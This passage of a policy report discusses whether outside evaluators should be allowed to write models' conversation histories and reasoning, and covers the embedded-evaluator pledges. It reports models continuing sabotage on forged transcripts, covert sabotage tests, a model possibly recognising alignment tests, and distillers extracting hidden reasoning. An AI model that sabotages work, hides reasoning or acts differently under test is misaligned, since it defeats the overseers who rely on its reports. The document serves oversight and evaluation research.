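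Vetting wouldn't reliably keep attackers out, since distillers who already run thousands of fake accounts could also pose as a research group. Honest evaluators might leak secrets too. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

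Providers can also argue that these tests are a low priority. If no customer can make a model finish a half-written sentence, a failure there harms no customer, and testers could work on attacks that are still possible. The results also may not carry over to normal use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested. He was talking about evaluations in general, but an invented conversation history is an especially artificial setting.

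### What evaluators could learn

Evaluators can reply that a model might reach the same state by itself during a long task. Suppose a model never starts sabotage in 3,000 test runs. The true rate could still be about 0.1%, because after N runs without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly

3 ÷ N

If customers then run the model a million times, it might start sabotage up to 1,000 times. Ordinary tests haven't measured how often it would continue once it had started. On AISI's forged transcripts, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 1%. At those rates, Mythos 5 would continue up to 140 times and Opus 4.8 up to 10, though both had the same clean record in ordinary tests. This assumes that a model continues its own sabotage as often as sabotage that someone else wrote for it, which nobody has shown.

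Evaluators can also point out that some customers can still create these states, depending on the provider, the endpoint and the date. DeepSeek accepts prefills, and older accounts can edit histories on Opus 5.5 and keep the later reasoning. But this argument gets weaker as providers extend their checks.

Accidents inside the company seem a better reason to test prefills than theft of a model's weights. Developers run their own models with software that can write any turn, and a fault in that software could give a model a history that isn't its own. Thieves who stole the weights would face none of the server's restrictions, but they could also edit the weights to remove refusals, which worked well in Struppek and colleagues' study. A model that resisted every prefill would therefore still be dangerous in their hands.

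Evaluators also want to check what developers report about their own models, such as Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 is more vulnerable to prefills than other recent Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, learned of weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence when it examined the company's earlier case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* points out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic also told METR privately that the company's test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Neither issue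 involved prefills, but they made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Facts that could settle the dispute

The value of an exception depends largely on whether forged histories predict what a model does after genuine misconduct. Anthropic could help to find out by letting outside testers resume its internal transcripts of destructive actions partway through the misconduct, in two versions. One would keep the genuine history, including Claude's reasoning. In the other, someone else would have rewritten Claude's turns and reasoning to the same effect. If Claude continued the misconduct about equally often in both, forged histories would be a fair test of real behaviour. If it stopped much more often in the rewritten version, evaluators would gain less from an exception, at least until they could write better forgeries.

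The two sides also need to know how much could leak. A test with 50 scenarios and 100 continuations of each needs 5,000 replies. If a provider capped an evaluator's key at that number, a thief could get no more than that from it. Anthropic describes distillation as industrial in scale, so the cap should make the key much less valuable, but its explanation doesn't cover how small a sample would still be worth stealing. A cap does little against someone who wants a single dangerous answer. To guard against that, the provider could leave its filters on for subjects such as biological weapons, except for testers who need to work on them.

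The argument about priorities is a poor reason to refuse an exception. It may explain why a company doesn't spend its own time on these tests, but outside evaluators would run them, and the provider would only have to vet the evaluators and secure the access route. The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, but caps and filters can reduce it, so it is a better reason to keep the exception narrow than to refuse one.

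### Access outsiders had before the 2026 pledges

Special access has often meant getting a model early or without filters, and neither lets a tester write the model's turns. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* quotes a promise of access to major new models before and after release, but mentions no control over conversation history. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the British institute pre-release access for testing by June 2024. When the British institute tested Mythos 5 two years later, it could write the conversation history, including the model's reasoning.

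In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, but the testers used public APIs, so they had only as much control over the conversation history as any customer. OpenAI's testers had more control than they would now, because the Claude models they tested still accepted prefills when extended thinking was off.

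The tests the two companies describe in detail relied little on forgery. One of Anthropic's automated auditors could only talk to the tested model, set its system prompt and keep notes. OpenAI replayed sequences of user messages that human testers had developed against particular models. Only the user's side was fixed, so each model presumably wrote its own replies.

The exchange did show how missing reasoning can complicate a comparison. Bowman and colleagues could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and their software did not preserve hidden reasoning between turns. In one test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. The team attributes most of the gap to how well the models could work in this setup, and warns that losing the reasoning could have especially disadvantaged o3 and o4-mini.

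For its review of the Opus 4.6 report in February and March 2026, METR mostly examined documents. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages that the public version leaves out, and answered more than two dozen questions. The review does not mention control over conversation history. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to reject prefills on the public API, and reading Anthropic's documents could not replace testing the model with prefills. METR was concerned that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it recommended stronger methods, such as fine-tuning the model to find out how well it can hide misaligned reasoning.

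METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR reports that the only redaction was to reword one minor issue. METR wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact a review but not veto it.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The pledges and the accord are voluntary.

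In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it knows itself. It started with METR. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment team. Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. METR has more freedom than it had in February, because Anthropic can ask for redactions only in categories agreed beforehand and does not intend to block METR's report.

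Access on these terms probably includes control of the conversation history, because Anthropic's own staff use prefills and forged turns in their tests. But it may not extend to every evaluator. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic plans three tiers with different access and publication rights, and Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with.

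Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, but some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

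- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will place six people in the company for four months. They can query versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample saved versions of the model and run its own experiments to draw out bad behaviour.
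- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

An evaluator who can query a saved model can't necessarily write its earlier turns or its reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff can read raw reasoning and use some of their own tools and tests on the models, but it doesn't mention prefills or edited histories. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says the pilot's access is not comparable to an employee's.

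Critics agree that this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Even with access to employees and internal messages, an evaluator who wants to run continuation tests would still need technical permission to write the conversation history.

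Testers outside these programmes need different help. At a 2024 workshop, many speakers called for legal and technical protections known as safe harbours, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). A safe harbour could protect a good-faith tester from a lawsuit or an account ban. But the server would still reject requests with an edited history, so the provider would also have to switch off the restriction for that tester.

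### What a grant would have to specify

The middle column below lists terms inferred from the tests described earlier. The right-hand column lists precedents and related proposals, none of which fully covers a term.

| Subject | What the grant should allow or require | Precedent or related proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Unfinished final turns, with reasoning on or off | Anthropic's own tests |
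| Reasoning | Evaluators can write reasoning into forged turns and read the model's full reasoning | AISI's tests of Mythos 5; Transluce can read raw reasoning at OpenAI |
| Sharing | Approved groups can exchange transcripts with the reasoning intact | Anthropic links accounts within one parent organisation |
| Model version | The same version as the public one, with filters on and off | Both companies relaxed filters in the 2025 exchange |
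| Logging | A record of every request, which the provider can't use for training | METR proposes keeping some tests off-limits to developers' tuning |
| Publication | Evaluators decide their conclusions and can say what the provider withheld | METR's terms at Anthropic; Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI |

A provider doesn't have to grant all of this at once, because the permissions carry different risks. Anthropic's case against distillation concerns Claude's real reasoning, and neither a prefill written by the evaluator nor invented reasoning in a forged turn contains any of it. If the model then reasons further, the API can return the new reasoning encrypted, as it does now. The evaluator couldn't check for covert behaviour, but could still count how often the model carried on. A provider worried about distillation could allow prefills and invented reasoning first, with filters against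 misuse.

Letting an evaluator edit the history that precedes Claude's real reasoning, while keeping that reasoning, is riskier because distillers used this method to get Claude to print its reasoning. The provider could run these tests on its own premises, or compare each reply with the encrypted reasoning before releasing the reply. The comparison would catch copying but could miss a close paraphrase.

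Anthropic could link the accounts of approved evaluators, as it already does for accounts within a single company, so that one institute could repeat another's test with the same reasoning in the conversation history.

The grant should also specify the exact model version and which filters and hidden instructions apply. If requests may pass to another model, as with Fable 5, the evaluator needs to know which model wrote each reply. The evaluator also needs to repeat the test on later versions to see whether a weakness is gone. A pilot of six weeks or four months may be too short for that.

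The provider needs logs to detect a stolen key or an attempt to extract reasoning, but they also reveal the evaluator's tests. If the provider trains on the logs, the next model may do well on those transcripts without being any less likely to continue misconduct. METR's proposal that developers set aside some alignment tests and never tune against them addresses the same problem. The exception could give the logs to a security team and bar the teams that train models from using them. The evaluator also needs a log that shows what the model received and any reasoning the API dropped.

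Most of the dispute over freedom to publish has been about redactions. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain the limits of its work in public. Even fair redactions can make an evaluator's work harder to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem after METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was developing its models, saying the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

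A forged transcript that reliably gets a model to misbehave is also an attack, so an evaluator could publish the misbehavior rates and the method but give the transcripts only to other approved evaluators. If the test used an unreleased model, the grant should say when the evaluator can publish the results. Transluce can't publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models, though the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, so the final decision on them stays within OpenAI's governance.
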